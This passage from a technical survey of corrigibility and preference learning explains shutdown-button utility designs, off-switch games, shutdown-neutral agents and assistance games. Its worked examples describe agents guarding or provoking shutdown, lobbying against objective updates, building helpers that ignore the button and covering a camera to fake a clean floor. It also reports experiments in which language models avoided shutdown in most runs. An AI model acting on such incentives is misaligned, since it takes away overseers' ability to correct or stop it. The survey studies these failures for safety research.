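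$$\sum_t 2^{-t}\left[2\cdot2^{-t}+1\cdot(1-2^{-t})\right]=\frac43$$

so action 2 is better. The beliefs and the rewards are the same in both cases.

Ebtekar and Cohen point out that their agent has a version of this kind, in which modelled rewards would stay between 0 and 1 and a missing reward would count as −L. A program that stopped producing output when the lens was first covered would then serve the same purpose as the alarm. Wyeth and Hutter caution that interpreting the missing probability as ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst, and they suggest looking for a principled way to redistribute it. An agent that redistributed it would lose this source of caution, so designers who want pessimism have to choose it for the sake of safety.

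## Can it be built to accept correction and shutdown?

A Golden Handcuffs agent gives up control when its own estimate of value falls. But its owners may notice a problem that the agent doesn't, and they then need to be able to change its objective or switch it off. Researchers call an agent that lets them do this corrigible.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, describe what this involves. A corrigible machine tolerates or helps with attempts to alter it or turn it off. It doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers, it tends to repair broken safety measures, and it preserves people's ability to correct it as it modifies itself or builds new systems. To make the problem manageable, they study a machine with a shutdown button and look for a utility function that meets five conditions:

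1. The machine shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing it.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to press it.
4. It has an incentive to build other machines only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal objective.

Adding penalties for deception and for blocking the shutdown button isn't enough, because an agent that gains from misleading its programmers will search for ways to do so that the penalty's definition misses. Soares and colleagues think it is a mistake to build a machine that runs such a search, even if the search is likely to fail. They would rather fix the design that creates the incentive than add penalties to counteract it.

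### Setting a price on shutdown

In their model, the machine acts, the programmers press the button or don't, and the machine acts again. Suppose a cleaning robot gets 10 for its normal work if nobody presses the button. If somebody does, it gets c for shutting down and less for anything else, so it shuts down. The chance of a press is 50% if the robot doesn't interfere. It can lower this to 10% by guarding the button or raise it to 90% by provoking its owners, but either distraction reduces the value of its normal work to 9.

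| First action | Expected utility | c = 0 | c = 9 | c = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just clean | 5 + 0.5c | 5.0 | 9.5 | 15.0 |
| Clean and guard the button | 8.1 + 0.1c | 8.1 | 9.0 | 10.1 |
| Clean and provoke the owners | 0.9 + 0.9c | 0.9 | 9.0 | 18.9 |

The robot leaves the button alone only if c is between 7.75 and 10.25. At lower values it guards the button, and at higher values it provokes its owners, perhaps by doing something harmful enough to make them press it. The range shrinks as manipulation gets easier, and if manipulation takes no effort, only c = 10 works.

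No fixed value of c stays right for long. If the robot finds a better mop and its normal work becomes worth 15, it has a reason to guard the button even with c = 9.

### Compensating the machine

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined someone with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. A very intelligent AI could take control of the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to the explosion, so that it would have no reason to take control of either.

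Soares and colleagues apply this to the button by replacing the fixed price with a correction that adjusts itself. Let $U_N$ be the normal utility function and $U_S$ one that rewards shutting down. If someone presses the button after the machine's first action a, the machine receives $U_S$ plus

$$f(a)=\mathbf{E}[U_N\mid\text{no press},a]-\mathbf{E}[U_S\mid\text{press},a]$$

The first term compensates the machine for the normal utility it would have had, and the second cancels what it expects to get from $U_S$. The machine therefore expects the same utility with or without a press:

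$$\mathbf{E}[U\mid a]=\mathbf{E}[U_N\mid\text{no press},a]$$

In the example, just cleaning is now worth 10 and each other action is worth 9, whatever the value of c. The robot won't give up even a little value just to change the chance of a press. It still shuts down when someone presses the button, because f doesn't depend on the robot's second action.

The same correction removes any incentive to keep the button working. Suppose the robot is building a helper, and making the helper obey the button would take a little extra effort. The designers try to enforce obedience by setting $U_S$ to −1,000 if the helper keeps running after a press.

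| Helper | Normal utility | $U_S$ after a press | Correction f | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the button | 9.9 | 0 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Ignores the button | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 10 |

The correction cancels the penalty, so the robot builds the helper that ignores the button. Soares and colleagues prove that it does this however small the saving and however large the penalty.

Some manipulation also remains. Suppose the robot will get 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Just watching the coin is worth 5. The robot could instead build an arm that presses the shutdown button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, so the formula values this plan at 10. The robot acts as though arranging to be shut down after bad luck prevented the bad luck. A robot that can't reach its button might commit itself to doing damage after bad luck, so that its owners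 press the button.

Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix the problem with the coin. The problem with the refund looks harder to fix because indifference works by giving the machine that refund. It is also unclear how much effort a machine should put into protecting its shutdown button, since one that put the button above everything else might use up valuable resources checking it repeatedly.

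### Changing the objective more than once

Owners would often rather correct a machine than stop it. Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, designed a safety layer for an agent whose owners can upload a new reward function whenever they like. When they replace an old function p with a new one i in state s, the agent receives a one-off correction of

$$V^*_p(s)-V^*_i(s)$$

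where $V^*_p(s)$ is the highest value obtainable from s if p stayed in force forever, and similarly for i. The correction makes up exactly for the change in the agent's prospects.

Holtman proves two results about an agent with this layer. At every step, the agent takes an action that would be optimal if its current reward function never changed. It is also indifferent to who or what controls the future signals from the upload terminal, provided that the signals received by the agent's computer affect the rest of the world only through the agent's actions.

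He tested the layer in a simulated car factory. The agent earned 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car, until the owners decided that petrol cars should earn −2. It could spend some resources on lobbying to delay this decision. An agent with the layer never lobbied. An agent without the layer did, and when it had enough influence, it prevented the decision for all 25 steps of the simulation.

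In a second simulation, the owners would eventually sabotage the petrol machinery if the factory kept making petrol cars after the update. The agent with the layer then lobbied at moderate levels of influence. Its compensation was based on a future in which it ignored the update and the owners soon sabotaged the machinery. Production before the update was safe from sabotage, so the agent gained by delaying the update. The layer therefore reduces manipulation but does not always prevent it.

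Planning as if the objective will never change can also make the agent waste effort. In one run, it stopped production just before the update to build extra petrol machinery that it never used. Holtman calls this "bureaucratic blindness" and compares it to an agency that keeps awarding grants under a discredited policy until the day the policy ends. His remaining concerns include that an agent might build other agents without a stop button or dismantle the terminal for spare parts. The layer also doesn't make the current objective safer, so a robot rewarded for clean pictures will still cover its camera. Holtman warns that people may not survive discovering some flaws.

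### A reason to want the switch

An indifferent machine has no reason to resist shutdown or to value its off switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that does have a reason to value the switch, because its goal is to maximise a human's utility but it is uncertain what that utility is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

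Suppose the robot is considering using a strong solvent. It thinks there is a 70% chance that the solvent is worth 10 to the owner and a 30% chance that it would ruin the floor, which is worth −20. Using it at once has an expected value of 7 − 6 = 1, and switching off has a value of 0. If the robot asks, an owner who knows what she wants will allow the solvent only in the good case, so asking has an expected value of 7, which is 6 more than using the solvent at once.

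In general, if U is the unknown value of the action and the human always decides correctly, the gain is

$$\Delta=\mathbf{E}[\max(U,0)]-\max(\mathbf{E}[U],0)\ \ge\ 0$$

The robot has a positive incentive to allow shutdown whenever it thinks that U could be either positive or negative, because being switched off can save it from a mistake.

The gain vanishes as the robot becomes certain. If the owner decides wrongly with probability e, the value of asking falls to 7(1 − e) − 6e, which is more than 1 only if e is below 6/13. Repeating the calculation for a more confident robot gives:

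| Robot's credence that the solvent would ruin the floor | Gain from asking an owner who never errs | Highest error rate at which asking still pays |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 46% |
| 1% | 0.2 | 2% |
| 0% | 0 | 0% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derive a formula for a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbf{E}[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\Pr(C)$$

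Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, π′ is the slope of π, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot does better by deferring if it is uncertain and the human is clearly more likely to allow better actions. So a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

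Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that is less confident than its evidence warrants chooses worse actions. The loss grows with the number of actions available. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), in which the robot estimates the human's utilities from signals, makes the more modest recommendation that designers avoid learning methods that ignore uncertainty.

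A more basic weakness is that the robot defers only because the human has information it needs. If it could get that information elsewhere, it might disable the switch, get the information, and then decide for itself. Soares and colleagues had already objected to relying on uncertainty, which helps only if the machine's way of resolving it is right. They imagined programmers who tell a machine to maximise people's inner satisfaction and expect to correct it by showing displeasure. The machine would be uncertain whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

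Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show that even a perfectly rational human isn't enough if the AI knows things that the human doesn't. In their example, an AI has code for deleting files and knows whether it is legacy or modern code. Only the human knows which version of the operating system is running. All four combinations are equally likely:

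| Operating system | Run legacy code | Run modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the human does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which gives an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75 if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Bypassing the switch is therefore part of the best joint plan, even though the AI wants exactly what the human wants.

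The AI can always defer if the human knows everything it knows. But when the human knows only some of it, giving the human more information sometimes makes the AI defer less. Allowing limited communication can also make it defer less. These games leave out much of what Soares and colleagues wanted, because the AI cannot build a successor and it shares the human's true objective, which removes most of its reasons to manipulate the human.

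### No preference about when to stop

The philosopher Elliott Thornley would rather design an agent that has no preference about when it is shut down. In 2024 he proved that an agent whose preferences meet six conditions, such as transitivity, will reliably prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press. If it prefers what it expects to happen with a press, it will reliably cause one.

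*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) develops the idea of an agent with Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is the whole course of events until shutdown. Such an agent has no preference between trajectories of different lengths. For example, a cleaning robot might prefer cleaning three rooms in an hour to cleaning two in an hour, but have no preference between either of these and cleaning six rooms in two hours.

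This differs from indifference. If the robot were indifferent between one hour and two, a small bonus for the second hour would make it prefer to stay on. Under POST, the bonus creates no such preference, because the trajectories still have different lengths. Thornley proves that POST, together with other conditions, implies neutrality, which means that the agent never makes a sacrifice to shift probability between trajectory lengths. Guarding the button usually takes some effort, so a neutral robot wouldn't do it.

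To train such agents, researchers give them less reward for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length. They then use two measures. For a policy π, let $p_l$ be the probability of a run of length l, $C_l$ the average number of coins the agent collects in runs of that length, and $C^*_l$ the most it could collect:

$$\text{Neutrality}=-\sum_l p_l\log_2 p_l\qquad\qquad\text{Usefulness}=\sum_l p_l\,\frac{C_l}{C^*_l}$$

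Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents in small grid worlds where pressing a button postponed shutdown. The agents scored close to the maximum on both measures. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports that the random choice of length carried over to new environments, both for language models and for simpler agents. In unfamiliar tests, the trained agents were significantly less likely to give something up to influence when they shut down.

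In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that neutrality wastes opportunities. Suppose a short run offers one coin and a long run offers 99. An agent that picks each length half the time has perfect scores on both measures but averages only 50 coins, while an agent that always postpones shutdown gets 99. Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure of usefulness isn't the same as the number of coins. The safety property requires this loss, because an agent that always took the longer run for more coins would have the motive to postpone shutdown that Thornley wants to remove.

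Thorstad also doubts that the sacrifice is worthwhile. Thornley's theorem assumes that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button and cares only about what happens afterwards. Thorstad points out that a request to shut down is evidence that carrying on may be disastrous, and that an agent may care about obeying requests. He gives the example of his dog, which wants to eat something disgusting off the pavement but drops it when told to. Like his objections to the power-seeking theorems, these points apply to forecasts about real systems but not to AIXI, which maximises only reward.

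The evidence on real systems is mixed. In an experiment that Thorstad discusses, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that telling three leading models exactly how to comply eliminated the resistance, so some of it may have been confusion about conflicting instructions. *ShutdownMod* (2026) allows broader tests by inserting shutdown requests into recordings of agents at work and letting the agent check that a request is genuine. Agents that refused sometimes wrote that they were prioritising the task.

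Neutrality rules out manipulation only if the robot would have to give up something it values and would be doing so to change the time of shutdown. A neutral robot might still deceive its owners about the state of the floor. Whether it would build a successor without a shutdown button depends on what counts as the end of a trajectory. If a trajectory ends when the original robot stops, the guarantee doesn't cover a successor that keeps working afterwards.

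### Five objectives in strict order

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, tries to satisfy all five of the original conditions at once. He first proves that ordinary reward maximisation can't do so in general, because an agent may gain by rewriting its rewards or resisting shutdown. He then gives the agent five objectives in Garber and colleagues' game:

- $U_1$, deference, is 1 if the agent waits for permission and −1 if it acts without permission or switches itself off.
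- $U_2$, access to the switch, is 0 if the chance that the switch works stays the same and negative if it changes.
- $U_3$, truthfulness, is 1 if everything the agent says is true and −1 otherwise.
- $U_4$, low impact, is a penalty between 0 and −1 for side effects, adapted from attainable utility preservation.
- $U_5$, the task, is worth between −B and B.

The agent maximises the weighted sum $\alpha_1U_1+\dots+\alpha_5U_5$. The weights fall steeply enough that success at the task can't make up for a failure of safety. If B is 1 and the smallest possible penalty for side effects is 0.5, weights of 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 meet Nayebi's conditions. The worst total after waiting is then

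$$10-6-5-1=-2$$

and the best total after acting without permission is

$$-10+6+1=-3$$

Waiting is therefore always better, regardless of what the agent and the human know or how badly the human decides. Similar comparisons rule out lies and avoidable side effects. Nayebi's single-round theorem states that every optimal policy waits, keeps the switch working, tells the truth, minimises side effects, and only then pursues the task.

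Much of this conclusion is already in the premises, because $U_1$ directly rewards waiting. The weighted sum is still a single number, and the negative result does not apply to it partly because the single-round game has no action for rewriting rewards.

The theorem also doesn't rule out every kind of manipulation. Among true, low-impact messages, the agent chooses the one that leads to the best result on $U_5$. If $U_5$ rewards clean pictures, the robot might ask for permission by saying, truthfully, that its plan will make the camera show a spotless floor all year. Nayebi proves that the agent benefits people on average if shutdown does no harm and the human refuses whenever the action looks worse than shutdown, but even a perfectly corrigible agent can leave a human who approves everything worse off.

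The multi-round version adds an action for creating successors and requires every successor to inherit the five objectives. This meets the condition on successors by stipulation, but leaves open how to stop an agent from creating a successor another way, such as by writing an ordinary-looking program.

Over T rounds, the probability that the agent acts without permission, lies or causes avoidable side effects is at most

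$$\varepsilon_\gamma\, C_\Delta\left(1+\gamma^{-1}+\gamma^{-2}+\dots+\gamma^{-(T-1)}\right)$$

where $\varepsilon_\gamma$ combines the errors in the agent's learned objectives and in its planning, and $C_\Delta$ is larger when the gaps between the weights leave less room for error. The bound is proportional to the errors but grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

It also applies only to very short-sighted agents, because one violation might bring more reward in every later round. The proof requires $\alpha_4$ to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights. Since $\alpha_1$, $\alpha_2$ and $\alpha_3$ are all larger than $\alpha_4$, this is possible only if γ is below 1/9, although Nayebi's appendix suggests that values up to 1/3 can work. With γ below 1/9, the sum in brackets exceeds 400 million after ten rounds. For larger γ, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards. His separate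 guarantee that people benefit over many rounds holds only if there are no errors and every safe situation has the maximum task value B.

A commenter on Nayebi's summary, *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, worried that an agent with strictly ranked goals would spend all its effort on the first, since in an uncertain world it could always make success slightly more likely. Nayebi replied that his safety objectives are tests of a single step, which the agent can pass completely, for example by waiting. The commenter accepted this but thought it would be hard to build an AI that really treats the objectives so short-sightedly.

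Nayebi regards learning the five objectives accurately as an ordinary machine learning problem. In the single-round case, with the weights above and a combined error of 0.01, the probability of failure is at most 3.2%. The proof requires the learned total to be close to the true one in every possible history, but training usually controls only the average error on the training examples. A learned measure of side effects could be accurate in every ordinary room but wrong when a photograph is placed in front of the camera, and a capable optimiser would have a reason to find that case.

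## Can it learn what was intended instead of being told?

A corrigible machine lets people replace a bad objective after they notice the problem. Another approach is to have the machine work out what people want from what they say and do, instead of giving it a fixed objective of its own.

### A game in which only the human knows the reward

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as a game between a human and a robot, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. At each step both players receive the same reward,

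$$R(s,\,a^H,\,a^R;\,\theta)$$

where s is the state of the world, $a^H$ and $a^R$ are the two players' actions, and θ stands for what the human wants. Both players know how likely each θ was at the start, but only the human knows the true one. Both see the state and each other's actions. The off-switch game is a very small assistance game.

The robot learns to satisfy the human's desires without adopting them. If it sees that its owner wants coffee in the morning, it learns to bring her coffee, not to want coffee for itself.

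Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that in the best joint plan, the robot only needs to track the current state and its beliefs about θ. They also prove that once the human has stopped giving information, the robot should maximise the average of the possible reward functions, weighted by how probable it thinks each one is.

Suppose the cleaning robot is unsure whether its owner cares about the floor or the camera's picture. As before, cleaning is worth 0.80 either way, while covering the camera and guarding it is worth 0.95 if the owner cares about the picture and 0 if the owner cares about the floor. The robot is initially 90% confident that the owner cares about the picture, so covering the camera has an expected value of 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. This is higher than 0.80, so the robot fetches a photograph to cover the camera. Its owner sees this and objects.

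For AIXI, the objection would be an obstacle between it and its reward. In an assistance game, it is evidence about θ. How strong the evidence is depends on how likely the robot thinks the owner was to object in each case:

| Chance of objecting if the floor counts | Chance of objecting if the picture counts | Robot's new credence that the picture counts | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 32% | Clean |
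| 50% | 40% | 88% | Cover the camera |
| 5% | 95% | 99% | Cover the camera |

In the top row, the robot thinks the owner usually objects for good reason, and it changes its mind. In the middle row, it thinks she objects almost at random, and in the bottom row, that she objects to the things she wants. She makes the same correction each time, so the robot's safety depends on its model of how her behaviour relates to her wishes.

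The robot also learns from silence. If the owner watches it fetch the photograph and says nothing, the robot in the top row becomes 99% sure that the picture counts. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that what the robot learns from an action depends on everything else the human might have done, and that this is a distinctive feature of assistance games.

A person who knows that a robot is learning from her has a reason to teach it. In an example by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while a robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that inferred from this that she wanted only staples would make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead,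 she loses 0.02, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The best demonstration therefore isn't the best way to do the task, which is a problem for learning methods that assume people always act as if nobody were watching.

In a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen reward functions, robots did better after demonstrations designed to teach than after expert demonstrations. They learned best from a teacher when they assumed she was fairly good but imperfect. A robot that assumes her behaviour is random learns nothing from it, while one that assumes it is perfect can't tell apart the many reward functions that would produce the same behaviour.

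Owners who want different things may mislead a robot that learns from them. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang et al., 2020) notes that impossibility theorems from voting theory apply in this setting. If the robot maximises the sum of everyone's rewards, an owner who slightly prefers a clean hall may act as though nothing else mattered to her. The paper studies a game in which people have to demonstrate their preferences by making real choices, which reduces the incentive to mislead because exaggerating means giving up something they want.

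### Why behaviour alone is not enough

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that the robot can't learn from observation alone how its owner's behaviour relates to her wishes.

They describe a person as a pair (p, R). R is her reward function, and the planner p turns any reward function into a policy. The planner includes all her skills, biases and mistakes. A pair is compatible with her policy π if

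$$p(R)=\pi$$

For any policy π and any reward function, some planner p produces π from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because p can ignore the reward and always output π. Watching the person for longer doesn't help, since the theorem holds even if the machine has a full description of what she would do in every situation.

Some of the pairs compatible with the behaviour of the robot's owner are:

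| Her planner | Her reward function | What a machine would do if it maximised this reward in her place |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible, with some mistakes | A clean floor is good | Clean |
| As above, but aims for the opposite of what she wants | A clean floor is bad | Spread dirt |
| Ignores the reward | Everything is equally good | Anything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Doing exactly what she does is good | Copy her, mistakes included |

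Preferring the simplest explanation, as AIXI does, doesn't favour the top row over the others by much, if at all. Armstrong and Mindermann prove this using Kolmogorov complexity as the measure of simplicity. A short program can take the simplest compatible pair, run its planner on its reward to get π, and then build either of the bottom two rows from π. Those rows are therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair. The row in which she hates clean floors is about as complex as the top one, because a program can get it from the top row by putting one minus sign on the reward and another in the planner.

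They also conjecture that the sensible pair is considerably more complex than the simplest one. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods, more so for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair has to specify the size of every such error, while the pairs in the bottom two rows don't count anything as an error. People also disagree about which choices are errors, and change their minds when someone argues with them.

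The conjecture is the weakest part of the argument. Human behaviour is very complex, and the shortest program that generates it may contain wishes and a way of pursuing them. Critics also object that the same reasoning would undermine physics. A "law" that lists everything that happens, applied to an empty initial state, fits all the data and is only slightly more complex than the simplest theory, but nobody concludes that physicists can't find laws.

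*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* suggests an answer to the objection about physics. If two physical theories make identical predictions in every case, no data can distinguish them, but it doesn't matter which one an engineer uses. Two theories of a person's preferences can also make identical predictions, yet the machine would clean if it followed one and spread dirt if it followed the other.

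A robot that maximises its average reward function shows how fragile the choice is. If it considers only R and −R and gives R the probability w, the average is

$$wR+(1-w)(-R)=(2w-1)R$$

The robot serves its owner if w is even slightly above one half and works against her if it is slightly below. Evidence can't change w, so which it does depends on which of the two is simpler, and a different reference machine might reverse that order.

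Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility that machines can learn preferences. People often agree when they judge each other's wishes and mistakes, so they must share assumptions that don't come from observation. A machine needs some of these too. For example, assuming that people's objections usually reflect what they want would exclude the bottom row of the earlier table. A few assumptions like this would remove the most absurd explanations, but others that are almost as bad might take their place, and nobody knows how many assumptions would be enough.

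### Looking for goals that people are good at pursuing

Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, disagrees that inferring goals from a policy is hopeless. She suggests looking for goals that the person pursues well, relative to how hard the goal is to describe. A simplified version of her measure for a policy π is

$$g(\pi)=\max_U\left[\ \min_{\pi'}K(\pi')-K(U)\ \right]$$

where the minimum is over policies π′ that do at least as well as π on the utility function U. The measure compares the number of bits needed to do that well with the number needed to describe the goal.

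With unlimited computing power, this gives odd results. Shannon's exhaustive search is a short program that plays perfect chess, so no chess player would get a high score. Kosoy therefore regards this version as a toy model and wants one that also counts computing time. If only reasonably fast programs are allowed, the figures for a good chess player might look like this (the numbers are invented):

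| Goal | Bits to describe the goal | Bits in the shortest program that does as well | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win at chess | 2,000 | 50,000 | 48,000 |
| Lose at chess | 2,000 | 1,000 | −1,000 |
| Nothing in particular | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Make exactly the moves this player makes | 60,000 | 60,000 | 0 |

The goal of winning comes out far ahead, and the absurd explanations all fail. This is a good reply to Armstrong and Mindermann, but it works by adding the kind of assumption they ask for, which is that people are better than a simple program at getting what they want. The assumption may mislead the machine where people reliably fail. A smoker who wants to quit but skilfully finds cigarettes every day could look like someone whose goal is to smoke.

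It is also unclear whether the best-scoring goal is unique. Kosoy conjectured that if an AIXI-like agent is optimal for two utility functions, the functions must agree locally, up to a change of scale. She later noted that the conjecture is false as stated, because the agent behaves the same if you change the utility of everything that would follow an action it never takes, as long as the change doesn't make that action attractive. Other versions of the conjecture might still be true.

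### Regret bounds and traps

This measure is one part of Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, which aims at a general mathematical theory of agents. She wants its guarantees to take the form of regret bounds. In an environment μ, the regret of policy π over T steps is

$$\max_{\pi'}\mathbf{E}_\mu^{\pi'}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t\right]-\mathbf{E}_\mu^{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t\right]$$

which is the total reward of the best policy minus that of the agent. If an agent's regret is at most $\sqrt T$ in every environment of some class, it loses at most 100 over 10,000 steps, or 0.01 per step. Unlike BoMAI's theorem about competence, a regret bound compares both policies from the start.

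AIXI has no such bound over all computable environments, because some of them contain traps. Suppose that in one world action A leads to a reward of −1 forever and action B to +1 forever, and that in another world the rewards are swapped. An agent that chooses A gets 2 less per step in the first world than if it had chosen B. If it tosses a coin, it gets 1 less per step on average than the best action would give in either world. No learning algorithm can guarantee a smaller loss across both worlds, because its first choice is final.

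Delegation avoids this by occasionally letting an adviser choose the agent's action. In earlier work, Kosoy proved a regret bound for such an agent, assuming that the adviser avoids traps and that the agent's worlds have finitely many states and actions. In the example above, one question to an adviser who knows which world the agent is in reduces the regret to zero.

Learning can be impractically slow even without traps. Kosoy describes a world in which the agent earns reward only after typing a password of n + 1 random bits, and can try as often as it likes. This world is simple, since describing it takes about n bits, but the agent needs about $2^n$ steps to find the password, which for n = 40 is about a trillion. A useful regret bound therefore has to treat a random password differently from a regularity that an agent could discover by reasoning.

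The agent also can't hold an exact model of a world that contains it. Kosoy's answer is infra-Bayesianism, in which a hypothesis can be incomplete because it gives a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The agent plans for the worst distribution in the set. For example, the cleaning robot might model precisely how dust settles while allowing for anything the children might do. Kosoy's later paper on robust decision making extends regret bounds to these models. Another of her papers covers learners that give several predictions at once when they can't narrow them down to one.

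### Finding the user inside the world

Kosoy's most ambitious proposal is Physicalist Superimitation, since renamed Computational Superimitation. "Superimitation" means pursuing the same goals as someone else, but much better. The machine has to find the human among everything else that exists, whereas an assistance game starts with a human player and a channel for observing her actions.

To learn what was intended, the machine needs a description of the world in which it has no special place. AIXI's hypotheses are about its own observations and actions, as if these were more fundamental than atoms. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, by Kosoy and Appel, instead uses hypotheses about both the physical state of the universe and the results of computations. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform then determines, roughly, which programs a given universe is running, and a person counts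 as one of these programs.

For each hypothesis about the universe, the machine would do the following:

1. Use the bridge transform to find which computations are running, and the measure of goal-directedness to find which of these are agents.
2. Pick out the user by cause and effect. When the machine starts, it is in a room with one person who sees everything it prints and whom it watches through a camera. No other agent affects it, or is affected by it, so quickly and directly.
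3. Discard the hypothesis if it contains no user or more than one.
4. Infer the user's utility function from the program that she was before the machine began to influence her.

The machine then chooses the policy with the highest expected utility. Under each hypothesis, it measures utility with the utility function of the user that hypothesis describes. In a more elaborate version, the possible users bargain over the policy.

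Restricting step 4 to the past removes the incentive to change what the user wants. Covering the camera wouldn't help the machine either, because the utility function is about the world, not the camera's image. But the method for finding the user depends on how the room is set up. Kosoy warns that if another agent is in the room, the result could resemble *The Fly*, the film in which a scientist tests a teleporter without noticing a fly inside and is merged with it.

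Her standard of success is that the machine maximises the user's utility according to the user's own beliefs. Someone choosing which machine to run can only judge the options by their own beliefs. The machine would start from those beliefs and then take into account much more evidence, so it could still form more accurate ones.

The machine's beliefs might instead come to differ from hers. An AI that will have great influence over the world is a tempting target for manipulation, so it might come to believe that somebody is simulating it to influence what it does. Its user, who has much less influence, would have less reason to believe this about herself. Kosoy conjectures that physicalist agents in the same universe, with similar initial beliefs and mostly the same evidence, will reach similar conclusions. She argues that a convincing simulation of the AI must include the user it is watching,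 so both should expect to be in it. The argument might fail if a crude copy of the user is enough to fool the AI. It also assumes that people reason like physicalist agents, which Kosoy considers unclear.

The parts of the proposal have reached very different stages:

| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| Learning with incomplete hypotheses | Theorems, including regret bounds |
| Determining which computations a universe runs | Precise definition and theorems |
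| Measuring goal-directedness | Definition for unlimited computing power, a few simple properties |
| Identifying the user | Informal |
| Agreement between the machine's and the user's beliefs | Informal conjecture |
| An algorithm that could run | Unknown |

The original framework required that an agent never assign negative value to running a computation, so its goals couldn't include, for instance, preventing a simulation of someone suffering. In April 2025, *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* introduced definitions that remove this requirement, probably fixing a serious defect. These definitions improve the foundations, but they don't turn the informal steps into theorems.

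A common objection is that people don't have utility functions. Kosoy compares this to the objection that the sun has no exact centre of mass because nobody can say precisely which particles belong to it, though astronomers still use the concept successfully. She adds that anyone who asks which AI people should build already assumes that people have goals. This is a fair defence of utility functions as an approximation, but a powerful optimiser may push the world towards exactly the situations where the approximation is poor.

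### How much would people have to communicate?

Even a machine that knows who its user is may need a lot of information from her. Nayebi proved lower bounds on how much. In his model, N agents, human or artificial, exchange messages about M objectives until they probably agree, to within a small error, on how well each objective will be met. The agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power, but they may start with different beliefs.

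In the worst case, the number of bits they must exchange grows at least in proportion to

$$M\,N^2$$

According to *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, this requirement falls to M times N if the AIs need to agree with people but not with each other. Under further assumptions about how the agents communicate, it also grows in proportion to D, the number of states of the world that matter. For agents with limited computing power that learn from samples, it can grow exponentially with D when rare events matter. In one example, the resources needed exceed the number of atoms in the observable universe.

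Nayebi concludes that aligning a machine with all human values is intractable, but the bound on M doesn't show this by itself. With one person, one machine and a million objectives, the bound is a few million bits, ignoring constants and the required accuracy, which is less than many photographs contain. The task becomes intractable if there is a separate objective for each of an enormous number of states. Real values are probably more regular, since someone who dislikes mud in the hall will usually dislike it on the stairs too. The conclusion about rare events is more convincing. A robot that learns only from examples will need about a million of them, on average, to see a one-in-a-million situation once, and a capable optimiser might create that situation deliberately.

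He advises giving machines a few objectives that nearly everyone can accept, with corrigibility first. Kosoy, by contrast, considers corrigibility an unnatural concept that will be hard to formalise, and would rather aim directly at the user's goals.

### Who is the human in the game?

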